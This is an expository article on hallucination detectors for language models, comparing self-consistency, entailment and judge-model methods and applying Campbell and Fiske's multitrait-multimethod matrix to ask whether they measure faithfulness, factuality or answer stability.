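# Do hallucination detectors measure the same construct? A multitrait-multimethod analysis

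## Hallucination, its detectors, and what measuring the same thing means

A language model hallucinates when it writes something that is false or that isn't supported by the source it should rely on. Hallucination detectors are programs that score a model's output for such content so that developers can filter it, count it, or compare models. Different kinds of detectors often disagree about the same output.

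*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a model is asked what colour the sky is on a clear day. The answer key is the single word "Blue", and the model answers that the sky is blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean. Suppose three detectors score this answer. The first asks the model the question ten more times. The model says blue every time but names azure about as often as cerulean, so the detector returns a medium risk. The second checks whether the answer key supports everything in the answer, and it returns a high risk because the key doesn't mention cerulean. The third is a separate language model instructed to flag only false statements, and it passes the answer.

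The three detectors may all measure one property, some of them badly, or each may measure a different property well. Averaging them makes sense in the first case but usually not in the second. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, to help resolve it. The question here is whether hallucination detectors measure the same thing in the sense that this matrix can test.

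### Two meanings of one word

Faithfulness is whether the source document given to the model supports the output. Factuality is whether the output is true, regardless of what the source says. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, illustrates the difference with a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Conversely, a summary that repeats the passage's claim is faithful but false. A reader who needs an accurate record of the passage, errors included, would reject the first summary, and a reader who wants to learn about water would reject the second, but both would call the fault a hallucination.

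Researchers use "faithfulness" and "factuality" inconsistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and reserves factuality for agreement with world knowledge. But it notes that some researchers take the source document as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. A detector's name is therefore weak evidence of what its designers meant it to measure.

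Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, note that a body of evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. (They also tie factuality to world knowledge at a given date, since what is true changes.) The cerulean answer is in the undetermined group, and Valjakka and colleagues' two labelling criteria differ in how they treat this group. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support even one of its claims. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific claim such as a date or a name is false. If the question asks for the capital of France, the answers "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" fail under both criteria. A correct answer with a true addition that isn't in the reference fails only under reference faithfulness.

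Neither criterion exactly matches the plain definitions. The reference is an answer key that the model never saw, so being supported by it is not quite the same as being faithful to a source. Under the factual-correctness criterion, a true answer would count as incorrect if the key were wrong.

### Three kinds of detector

A self-consistency detector samples several answers to one question from the same model and flags content on which they disagree. It directly measures answer stability, or how closely the answers agree in meaning. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) points out that it can therefore miss errors that a model repeats confidently.

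An entailment detector tests whether a reference text supports a claim. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to decide whether one text supports another. False claims fail this test, but so do true claims that the reference text doesn't address.

A judge model is a language model prompted to rate or classify another model's output. It can be prompted to look for either kind of hallucination, and its verdict can depend on what it learned in training as well as on any text in the prompt.

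### Two thermometers and a barometer

A construct is a property that we can't observe directly and that a measurement is meant to reflect. Temperature, for example, is the construct that the height of a liquid column or the number on a display is meant to reflect. A detector's score is meant to reflect factuality or faithfulness in roughly the same way.

If you hang a liquid thermometer, an electronic thermometer and a barometer on the same wall and record their readings at noon every day for a year, some of the variation in each instrument's readings will be random error, because you misjudge the line or the display flickers between two digits. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. If a thermometer's readings have a variance of 25 over the year, and random error contributes 1 of that, its reliability is 24/25, or 0.96. Reliable readings can still be wrong,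 since a thermometer hung above a radiator can very reliably measure the radiator's heat instead of the room's temperature.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods intended to measure the same property, as when two thermometers rise and fall together. The methods need to differ because similar methods can share a source of error. Two thermometers of the same make, both hanging in direct sun, would agree closely, partly because the sun was heating both.

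Discriminant validity is separation between measures intended for different properties. Two thermometers should follow each other more closely than either follows a barometer. Their readings need not be completely independent of the barometer's, since weather links temperature and pressure. But if a supposed thermometer followed the barometer as closely as it followed other thermometers, we would start to doubt that it was a thermometer. Seventeenth-century thermoscopes that were open to the air had this fault, because their liquid moved with air pressure as well as with heat. Similarly, two detectors that measure factuality should agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of faithfulness. Some overlap between factuality and faithfulness is still expected, because most source documents are mostly true.

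Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one score falls in step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such relation, to 1, where they rise and fall in step. Pearson correlation, the usual version, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Adding a constant to every score in one set changes neither. For example, a thermometer that always reads three degrees high correlates perfectly with a correct one. Similarly, two detectors can correlate strongly while reporting very different hallucination rates.

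AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's success, is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated output as riskier than a random sound one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For example, if two hallucinated outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because labels determine which outputs count as hallucinated, changing them can change the AUROC even if the detector stays the same.

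### What depends on the choice of detector

Measured hallucination rates vary with the labeller. Valjakka and colleagues had three small models each answer 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two reached a kappa of 0.81 (kappa is agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum). The researchers then ran automatic labellers over the same answers. The table shows the share of each model's answers that each labeller marked as hallucinated, calculated by adding the labeller's published bias to the human rate.

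| Labeller | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| NLI model, answer key as reference | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, prompt: flag whatever the key does not support | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, prompt: flag contradictions and false specifics | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B as judge, prompt: flag contradictions and false specifics | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

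Mistral-7B's rate ranges from about 13% to 99% on the same set of answers. The two GPT-5.4 rows differ only in the prompt, so the gap between them looks like a change in the property being measured. The bottom row exactly reverses the human ordering of the three models, but this is probably because the Llama judge does the job poorly. It missed 117 of the 153 Mistral answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated. It was also grading its own answers in one column, though that doesn't explain the swap between Gemma and Mistral. The rates alone can't distinguish a change in the property being measured from a poor judge.

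Even detectors that all aim to measure faithfulness can rank the same models differently. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined dialogue summaries from six systems. According to human labels, 49.0% of one system's summaries contained an unsupported claim, the highest rate of the six. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, that system's rate was 19.2%, the lowest of the six. With MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small model trained to check claims against documents, it was 78.8%, the highest. The systems may not really differ in faithfulness, since the human labels, compared claim by claim, showed no significant difference between any two of them. GPT-4-turbo's verdicts nevertheless showed significant differences in five of the fifteen pairs, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that some systems were better than others.

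A team that tests a fix for hallucination with only one detector could report success or failure depending on which detector it uses. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored replies from 37 language models on FaithDial, a set of dialogues in which each reply should rest on a given passage. Using larger models made a significant difference when GPT-4 was the judge, but not on Critic, an NLI-based classifier (p = 0.289). Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions, helped on both of these but had no significant effect on a measure of similarity between reply and passage (p = 0.116). These non-significant results do not prove that there was no effect.

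Such conflicts can arise when models refuse to answer. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but improved their scores from Critic and GPT-4. Labelling rules also treat refusals differently. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators did not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of detectors on question answering, counted refusals as hallucinations. Training a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess wrongly would therefore lower its hallucination rate under the annotators' rule but not under the other.

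### Why one good benchmark score is not enough

Detectors with the same accuracy can behave quite differently, so accuracy alone can't establish whether they measure the same property. On the dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia report almost equal balanced accuracy for GPT-4-turbo (68.5%) and MiniCheck-RoBERTa (68.8%). Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a detector passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. GPT-4-turbo passed 96% of supported claims and caught 41% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa passed 75% and caught 63%. This difference doesn't prove that the two measure different properties, because some of it may come from how strictly each detector sets its threshold for passing a claim.

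A detector's score also depends on how the answers are labeled. *The Illusion of Progress* tested perplexity, which is higher when a model gave its own words lower probability, on Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries. The AUROC was 0.852 with labels based on word overlap with the answer key but 0.584 with labels from a judge model, even though the answers and perplexity scores were the same. Word-overlap labels are sensitive to answer length, and the same paper found that length alone could rival much more elaborate detectors. A detector that was measuring length might therefore have done well on a benchmark with such labels.

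Bad labels can also make detectors look useless. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) ran four detectors on two small models. AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.89 on one set of questions, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on another set with a different automatic labeller. Mittal and Mittal attribute the low scores to the labeller, which marked about 60% of the answers correct, although published accuracy for models of that size is below 30%. That is plausible, but the questions changed along with the labeller, so the comparison is less clean than the one with perplexity.

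Even with perfect labels, a detector may succeed by picking up a cue that happens to accompany the hallucinations in the benchmark. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes SAPLMA, a classifier meant to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that it predicted something closer to "true and contains no negation", because its accuracy dropped to chance when they negated the test sentences. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that matrix entropy, another score computed from internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on severe factual errors in mathematics and a nearly perfect one on incoherent text. If the false answers in a benchmark were also incoherent, a high AUROC would not show which fault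 the detector had picked up. Neither detector belongs to the three families above, but detectors that don't use internal activations can have the same problem.

Belikova and Rykov conclude that a score characterises a detector and a benchmark together. A benchmark with a single set of labels can provide convergent evidence by showing whether the detector agrees with those labels. It can't provide discriminant evidence, which would show that the score is distinct from a measure of some other property. That requires measuring a second property on the same outputs, such as faithfulness alongside factuality.

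## What self-consistency, entailment and judge detectors compute

Every detector compares a model's output with something else, such as a document, more outputs from the same model, or what another model learned in training. Many detectors use an NLI model to make the comparison, including several that don't have "entailment" in their names.

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it (neither entails nor contradicts it). The three probabilities add up to 1. For example, "Ana owns two dogs" entails "Ana owns a dog", contradicts "Ana has no pets", and is neutral towards "Ana owns a cat". The order matters, since "Ana owns a dog" doesn't entail "Ana owns two dogs".

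### Self-consistency detectors

A model that has learned a fact well will usually repeat it each time you ask, whereas its guesses tend to vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this idea. It needs no database of facts and no access to the model's internal probabilities. They had GPT-3 write a passage with its sampling randomness set to zero, then had it write 20 more from the same prompt with the randomness turned up. They tried five ways of comparing the first passage with the others. The version with an NLI model, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, has four steps:

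1. Split the first passage into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on each sentence 20 times, each time with a different sampled passage as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis.
3. Average the 20 probabilities of contradiction to get the sentence's score.
4. Combine the sentence scores into a score for the whole passage.

Studies differ in how they compute an answer's overall score. Manakul and colleagues average the sentence scores, while *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors, takes the highest. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer scores 0.90 and the other nine score 0.05, the average is 0.135 and the maximum is 0.90. Any threshold between those two values would flag the answer if the maximum is used but not if the average is. Mittal and Mittal score the answer as a whole, using the fraction of samples that contradict it as their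 SelfCheckGPT-NLI score.

The versions also treat neutral results differently. In the original, Manakul and colleagues drop the neutral probability and divide the probability of contradiction by the sum of contradiction and entailment. Li and colleagues use the contradiction probability unchanged. If a sample doesn't mention a detail, the NLI model might return 0.90 for neutral, 0.08 for contradiction and 0.02 for entailment. The original formula then gives 0.08/0.10, or 0.80, which looks like a strong contradiction, while Li and colleagues' score is 0.08.

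Semantic entropy, the other well-known self-consistency method, measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a hallucination detector. You sample several answers to a question, then put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. The question counts as part of both texts, because the bare word "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris" until you know what the question was. If p is the probability of a cluster, the semantic entropy is

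H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the clusters. H is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it is highest if no two do.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 (with natural logarithms). If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers form one cluster with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Entropy computed over the exact wordings would be 0.94 in both cases.

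The original method finds a cluster's probability by adding the probabilities the model gave its answers. These are unavailable for many commercial models, so Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version, in which a cluster's probability is its share of the sampled answers. They drew ten answers per question, so the discrete entropy could not exceed log 10, or about 2.3.

The clusters depend on the NLI model and on how strictly the method defines equivalence. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 outputs by hand and found that their NLI model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. But strict mutual entailment can separate answers most readers would treat as the same. When asked when a television service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse,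 so Farquhar and colleagues' method put the answers in different clusters and wrongly predicted a hallucination.

In its basic form, semantic entropy gives each question a single score. If a model answers "Paris" to one user and "London" to another who asked the same question, both answers have the same semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT-NLI would normally score them differently, because it compares each answer with the samples.

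Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy over those answers plus the original claim, and averaged over the questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler method, sorting 25 resampled texts by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or are neutral towards it, and computing the entropy over those three groups. This entropy is 0 whether all 25 texts contradict the claim or all 25 entail it, whereas SelfCheckGPT-NLI would give the contradicted claim a score near 1.

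Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This excludes errors that a model repeats consistently, so they don't present their method as a general measure of factuality.

Both methods are still in use. Li and colleagues and Mittal and Mittal include them in their 2026 comparisons, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them among the basic detection methods. Much of the newer work keeps the repeated sampling and replaces another part:

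- *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters answers by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), so it needs no NLI model.
- Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, breaks each sampled answer into claims and measures how much the sets of claims overlap.
- *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which maps the current methods, describes one that turns the clusters into the options of a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability that the model gives to each option.

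*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clusters made by a language model, an NLI model and embeddings with clusters made by a person. None of the three methods reproduced the person's clusters perfectly, and none was clearly best on every measure.

The main practical drawback of sampling several answers is the computation it takes, which *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts at often 5 to 10 times that of producing a single answer. Sampled answers often begin with the same words, so Gao, Liu and colleagues reused the computation for those shared openings. Together with other changes, this made sampling up to three times faster.

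### Entailment detectors

The simplest entailment detector uses the whole reference text as the premise and the whole output as the hypothesis, but it can miss unsupported sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) give an example in *SummaC* in which an NLI model put the probability that a document entailed its summary at 0.91, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. They blame the training data, which consists mostly of pairs of single sentences.

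SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair, with the document sentence as the premise. For the same example, the probabilities of entailment were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
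| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support from any one document sentence. It then averages these values to get 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the summary would have scored 0.985. A single mistake by the NLI model can change a maximum a lot, so Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses all the values in each column.

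Sentences can contain several claims, and evidence for one claim can be spread over several sentences. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, address both problems with a system called HallDetect. A language model first splits the output into claims. Its prompt tells it to copy the wording exactly, because a paraphrase might silently correct an error. HallDetect then cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes up to 31 overlapping passages of different lengths, and runs an NLI model on each claim with each passage as the premise. A claim's score is

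highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

where the two maxima can come from different passages. The risk score for the whole output is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores (for n claims, the nth root of their product). If any claim scores 0 or below, the risk is set to 1. One contradicted claim is therefore enough to flag the output, however well the source supports the rest.

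When the source doesn't mention a claim, both probabilities are small, so the claim's score is close to 0. Suppose an output has nine claims that score 0.95 and one unmentioned claim that scores 0.03. The risk is 0.33, below Oukelmoun and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, so the output passes. If the unmentioned claim had scored −0.01, the risk would have been 1. In a long output, whether an unsupported addition is flagged can therefore depend on which of the two small probabilities is larger. SelfCheckGPT-NLI's original formula has a similar weakness, because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers when a text is neutral.

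SummaC and HallDetect are both meant to measure faithfulness, since their premises come from a source document. With retrieved evidence as the premise, the same kind of NLI model can check something closer to factuality. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) retrieves the five most relevant sentences for each scientific claim, runs an NLI model on each sentence paired with the claim, and combines the five results into one verdict. One of Cherif's detectors does something similar with passages from sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search. Such a detector can still misjudge whether a claim is true if the search misses the relevant fact or finds a false statement.

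*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) appears to use the same procedure as an entailment detector, but with a judge model in place of the NLI model. It splits an answer into claims, then prompts a general language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the source supports each one. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

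### Judge models

A judge model's prompt normally contains the output to be graded, a definition or rubric, and instructions for the form of the verdict. It sometimes also contains evidence.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. The judge receives a question, reference evidence and a candidate answer, and must reply with a single word, True if the answer is hallucinated and False if not. The prompt defines a hallucinated answer as one containing information that is "incorrect, fabricated, or not supported by the evidence". This definition combines factuality with faithfulness, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict, as when an answer repeats an error in the evidence.

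*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about audio, gives each question its own rubric for what counts as a grounded answer. The judge also receives a written description of the audio and checks the answer claim by claim. If a question needs knowledge that the description lacks, the judge can search the web. The verdicts look alike, but some rest on the description alone and others partly on web pages.

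Some judges receive no source document. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), which studies how further training affects hallucination detection, the judge receives reference answers instead. In Li and colleagues' self-evaluation detector, the model that wrote an answer judges whether the answer is correct, with no evidence beyond the original task. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related method, P(True), in which the model receives a list of its own sampled answers and then judges whether one of them is true. P(True) therefore gives a judge model the kind of evidence that a self-consistency detector uses.

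Telling a judge to use only the source document may reduce the influence of what it learned in training, but can't remove it. An NLI model also learns some facts in training, though it is usually much smaller than a judge and its training task is narrower.

Judges report their verdicts on several scales. Some answer yes or no, and Cherif's judge returns the share of claims that it labels as supported. G-Eval, a general method for rating text with a language model, uses a scale from 1 to 5. According to *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026), the model first writes evaluation steps from a task description and criteria, and these steps become part of the grading prompt. If the judge's probabilities are available, you can average the possible ratings, weighted by probability. For example, a probability of 0.7 for a rating of 4 and 0.3 for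 a rating of 5 would give a score of 4.3. A yes-or-no verdict would lose such small differences.

Simple judges are still widely used. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that a basic judge was competitive with more elaborate detectors on answers based on retrieved documents.

### One answer, three detectors

Suppose a model reads the passage "Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889." A user asks when the tower opened and how tall it is, and the model answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 330 metres tall." Both sentences are true, but the passage doesn't mention the height, so the answer is factual but not fully faithful to the passage. The probabilities below are invented.

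For the self-consistency detector, we sample five more answers. All five give 1889 as the year, but they differ on the height. This may be because the tower was about 300 metres tall when it opened and 324 metres for some years before a new antenna raised it to 330 metres in 2022.

| Sampled answer | Contradiction with "opened in 1889" | Contradiction with "330 metres tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 1889, 330 metres | 0.01 | 0.02 |
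| 1889, 324 metres | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1889, 330 metres | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1889, 300 metres | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 1889, 324 metres | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.59 |

If we take the highest sentence score, as Li and colleagues do, SelfCheckGPT-NLI returns 0.59. The samples form three clusters with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2), or 1.05. Dividing by log 5, the maximum for five samples, rescales it to between 0 and 1 and gives 0.66.

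For the entailment detector, we use HallDetect's formula with the passage as the only premise. Suppose the NLI model gives the claim about 1889 an entailment probability of 0.98 and a contradiction probability of 0.01, so the claim scores 0.97. The claim about the height has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, so it scores 0.03. The geometric mean of the two scores is √(0.97 × 0.03), or 0.17, so the risk is 0.83.

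We ask the judge whether the answer contains a false statement. It assigns a probability of 0.06 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No", so the risk is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.90), or about 0.06.

At a threshold of 0.5, the self-consistency and entailment detectors flag the answer, but the judge passes it. The next table adds three variants. In the last row, "Yes" has an assumed probability of 0.93 and "No" has 0.04.

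| Detector | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI, highest sentence score | 0.59 | Flag |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI, average sentence score | 0.31 | Pass |
| Semantic entropy, divided by log 5 | 0.66 | Flag |
| Entailment, HallDetect's formula | 0.83 | Flag |
| Entailment, 1 minus SummaC's average | 0.49 | Pass |
| Judge, asked about false statements | 0.06 | Pass |
| Judge, asked about statements the passage doesn't support | 0.96 | Flag |

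The self-consistency detectors flag the height because the model's answers vary, while the entailment detector flags it for an unrelated reason, which is that the passage doesn't mention the height. If the model had said 330 metres every time, the self-consistency scores would have been close to 0 and the entailment score would still have been 0.83.

The variants also show that a verdict can change for different reasons. Changing the judge's question reverses the verdict, but it also changes the property the judge is supposed to assess. Replacing a maximum with an average reverses the verdict too, although it changes only how we combine the sentence scores.

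### Evidence, engine, unit and scale

Four features describe each of these detectors: the evidence it consults, what it uses to compare the output with that evidence, the unit it scores, and the scale of its result.

| Detector | Evidence | Engine | Unit scored | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Other answers from the same model | NLI model | Sentence, then passage | 0 to 1 |
| Semantic entropy | Other answers from the same model | NLI model or language model | Question | 0 to log of the number of samples |
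| SummaC | Source document | NLI model | Sentence, then summary | 0 to 1 (higher is better) |
| HallDetect | Source document | NLI model | Claim, then whole output | 0 to 1, with a jump to 1 |
| Retrieval with NLI (Cherif) | Retrieved passages | NLI model | Claim, then whole output | 0 to 1 |
| Prompted Qwen verifier | Source document | Language model | Claim | 0 to 1 |
| Judge in *FlashAttention with Statistics* | Reference evidence and the judge's training | Language model | Whole answer | True or False |
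| Self-evaluation | The model's own training | Language model | Whole answer | 0 to 1, or just 0 and 1 if probabilities are unavailable |

The usual family names mix up the first two features. "Self-consistency" describes the evidence, while "entailment" and "judge" mainly describe the engine. A detector can therefore belong to two families. SelfCheckGPT-NLI uses an NLI model to compare a model's answers with each other, and the standard form of semantic entropy uses an NLI model to decide which answers mean the same thing.

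SelfCheckGPT-NLI and semantic entropy are therefore not independent of entailment detectors, and often use closely related models. For SelfCheckGPT-NLI, Manakul and colleagues used a DeBERTa-v3-large trained on MNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs. HallDetect uses a DeBERTa-v3-large trained on MNLI and four other datasets. For semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues used an earlier DeBERTa model, also trained on MNLI. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SelfCheckGPT-NLI and semantic entropy use the same NLI model.

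An NLI model might wrongly treat "330 metres" and "1,083 feet" as contradictory. If some of the sampled answers use feet, SelfCheckGPT-NLI's score will then rise, and so will semantic entropy, because one cluster splits into two. If the source document uses feet, an entailment detector will also report a contradiction. All three scores could therefore rise even though the answer is true, stable in meaning and supported by the source. How often this happens has to be measured, since an NLI model may make different mistakes on short answers than on long documents.

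Replacing the NLI model doesn't necessarily remove the overlap between detectors. Farquhar and colleagues tried both DeBERTa and prompted language models for clustering and settled on GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5, semantic entropy no longer shares an NLI model with entailment detectors, but it may share weaknesses with judge models. SelfCheckGPT also has a version that prompts a language model to judge whether each sampled passage supports a sentence. A self-consistency detector that clusters by embeddings or counts overlapping words uses neither an NLI model nor a prompted language model, but it has its own weaknesses.

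To separate the effect of the evidence from that of the comparison method, Manakul and colleagues kept each method but replaced the sampled passages with the first paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article. The correlation between the detector's scores and human ratings of factuality rose from 0.74 to 0.79 with the NLI model and from 0.78 to 0.86 with a prompted language model, but fell from 0.65 to 0.29 with a simple word-frequency method. The researchers attribute the fall to the paragraph having too little text to estimate word frequencies.

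The experiment compared each detector with human ratings, so it didn't measure how closely the detectors agreed with each other. To measure that, we would need their scores on the same outputs, with the evidence and the engine recorded separately for each detector.

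## Deciding what is a trait and what is a method

Before computing any correlations, an analyst has to decide which property each score should reflect (the trait) and which features belong only to the measuring procedure (the method). This decision can't be made from the data alone. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and says that the line between the two depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. A psychologist measuring attitudes to authority would treat this tendency as a fault of the method, while one studying the tendency itself would treat it as the trait.

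In hallucination detection, answer stability can likewise be treated as a method of finding false statements, by sampling several answers, or as a trait in its own right, which may or may not accompany truth. This choice can reverse a conclusion even if every correlation stays the same, as Campbell and Fiske showed with some intelligence tests from the 1930s.

### One set of correlations, two conclusions

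R. L. Thorndike wanted to know whether a test of social intelligence measured anything that a test of general mental ability didn't. Campbell and Fiske sorted six of the subtests from his 1936 study by content and by task.

| Task | Social content | Abstract content |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Names and faces | Learning ability |
| Comprehension | Sense of humour | Comprehension |
| Vocabulary | Recognising mental states | Vocabulary |

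Six subtests give 15 correlations. The next table groups them by what the two subtests in each pair have in common.

| What the two subtests share | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Social content only | 0.23, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Abstract content only | 0.38, 0.48, 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Task only | 0.31 (memory), 0.48 (comprehension), 0.47 (vocabulary) | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.33 |

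If content is the trait and task is the method, the social subtests should correlate with each other more than unrelated subtests do. Their correlations average only 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the unrelated pairs. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data completely fail to establish social intelligence as a separate trait.

If task is instead the trait and content is the method, the correlations between subtests with the same task count as agreement between two methods rather than as a method effect. Those for comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) are higher than any of the correlations between unrelated subtests, so both traits show some validity, while memory (0.31) doesn't. The same 15 correlations can therefore be reported as a failure or a partial success, depending on whether content or task is treated as the trait.

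Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a table. They consider comparisons with the unrelated pairs the most generally relevant evidence because only these pairs have the same role in both arrangements.

### Detector families as methods

The most obvious design, the family design, treats the three families of hallucination detectors as methods, and faithfulness and factuality as traits. It has six cells, one of which has no score of its own.

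| Trait | Self-consistency detector | Entailment detector | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No separate score | Source document as premise | Asked whether the source supports the output |
| Factuality | Disagreement among samples | Retrieved passages as premise | Asked whether the output is true |

We can easily fill the judge's two cells by changing only the prompt. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) did this to label a dataset. It gave GPT-4o, with web search, one prompt to label each claim as faithful or unfaithful to the retrieved passages and another to label it as true, false or unverifiable. People then checked the claims that GPT-4o had labelled false or unverifiable.

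A self-consistency detector has no equivalent instruction to change, so it returns the same score whichever trait we want to measure. If we entered that score in both cells, faithfulness and factuality would correlate perfectly in the self-consistency column. This would look like a large method effect, but only because we had copied the score. If we instead left the faithfulness cell empty, we couldn't test whether the method distinguishes the two traits.

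Sampling answers with and without the source document in the prompt would produce two separate scores. Fadeeva and colleagues similarly compute the probability that a model gives to its own claim with and without the retrieved passages. But this only changes what the model reads, and both scores still reflect the same property. Suppose a document wrongly says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. A model might answer 1899 every time with the document and 1889 every time without it. Both sets of answers are perfectly stable, so neither score shows that the first answer is faithful to the document but false, or that the second is true but unfaithful.

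### Evidence as the trait, engine as the method

The alternative, which we call the evidence design, defines each trait by the evidence a detector uses. Comparing an output with its source document measures faithfulness, comparing it with evidence about the world measures factuality, and comparing it with the model's other answers measures stability. The method is the engine that makes the comparison. Three traits and three methods give nine cells, and the detectors already described fill all of them.

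| Evidence (trait) | NLI model | Judge model | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document (faithfulness) | SummaC, HallDetect | Prompted Qwen verifier | Kulkarni and colleagues' similarity between reply and passage |
| World knowledge (factuality) | SelfCheckGPT-NLI with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | SelfCheckGPT's prompted version with the same paragraph | SelfCheckGPT's word-frequency version with the same paragraph |
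| Own samples (answer stability) | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | SelfCheckGPT's prompted version | SelfCheckGPT's word-frequency version |

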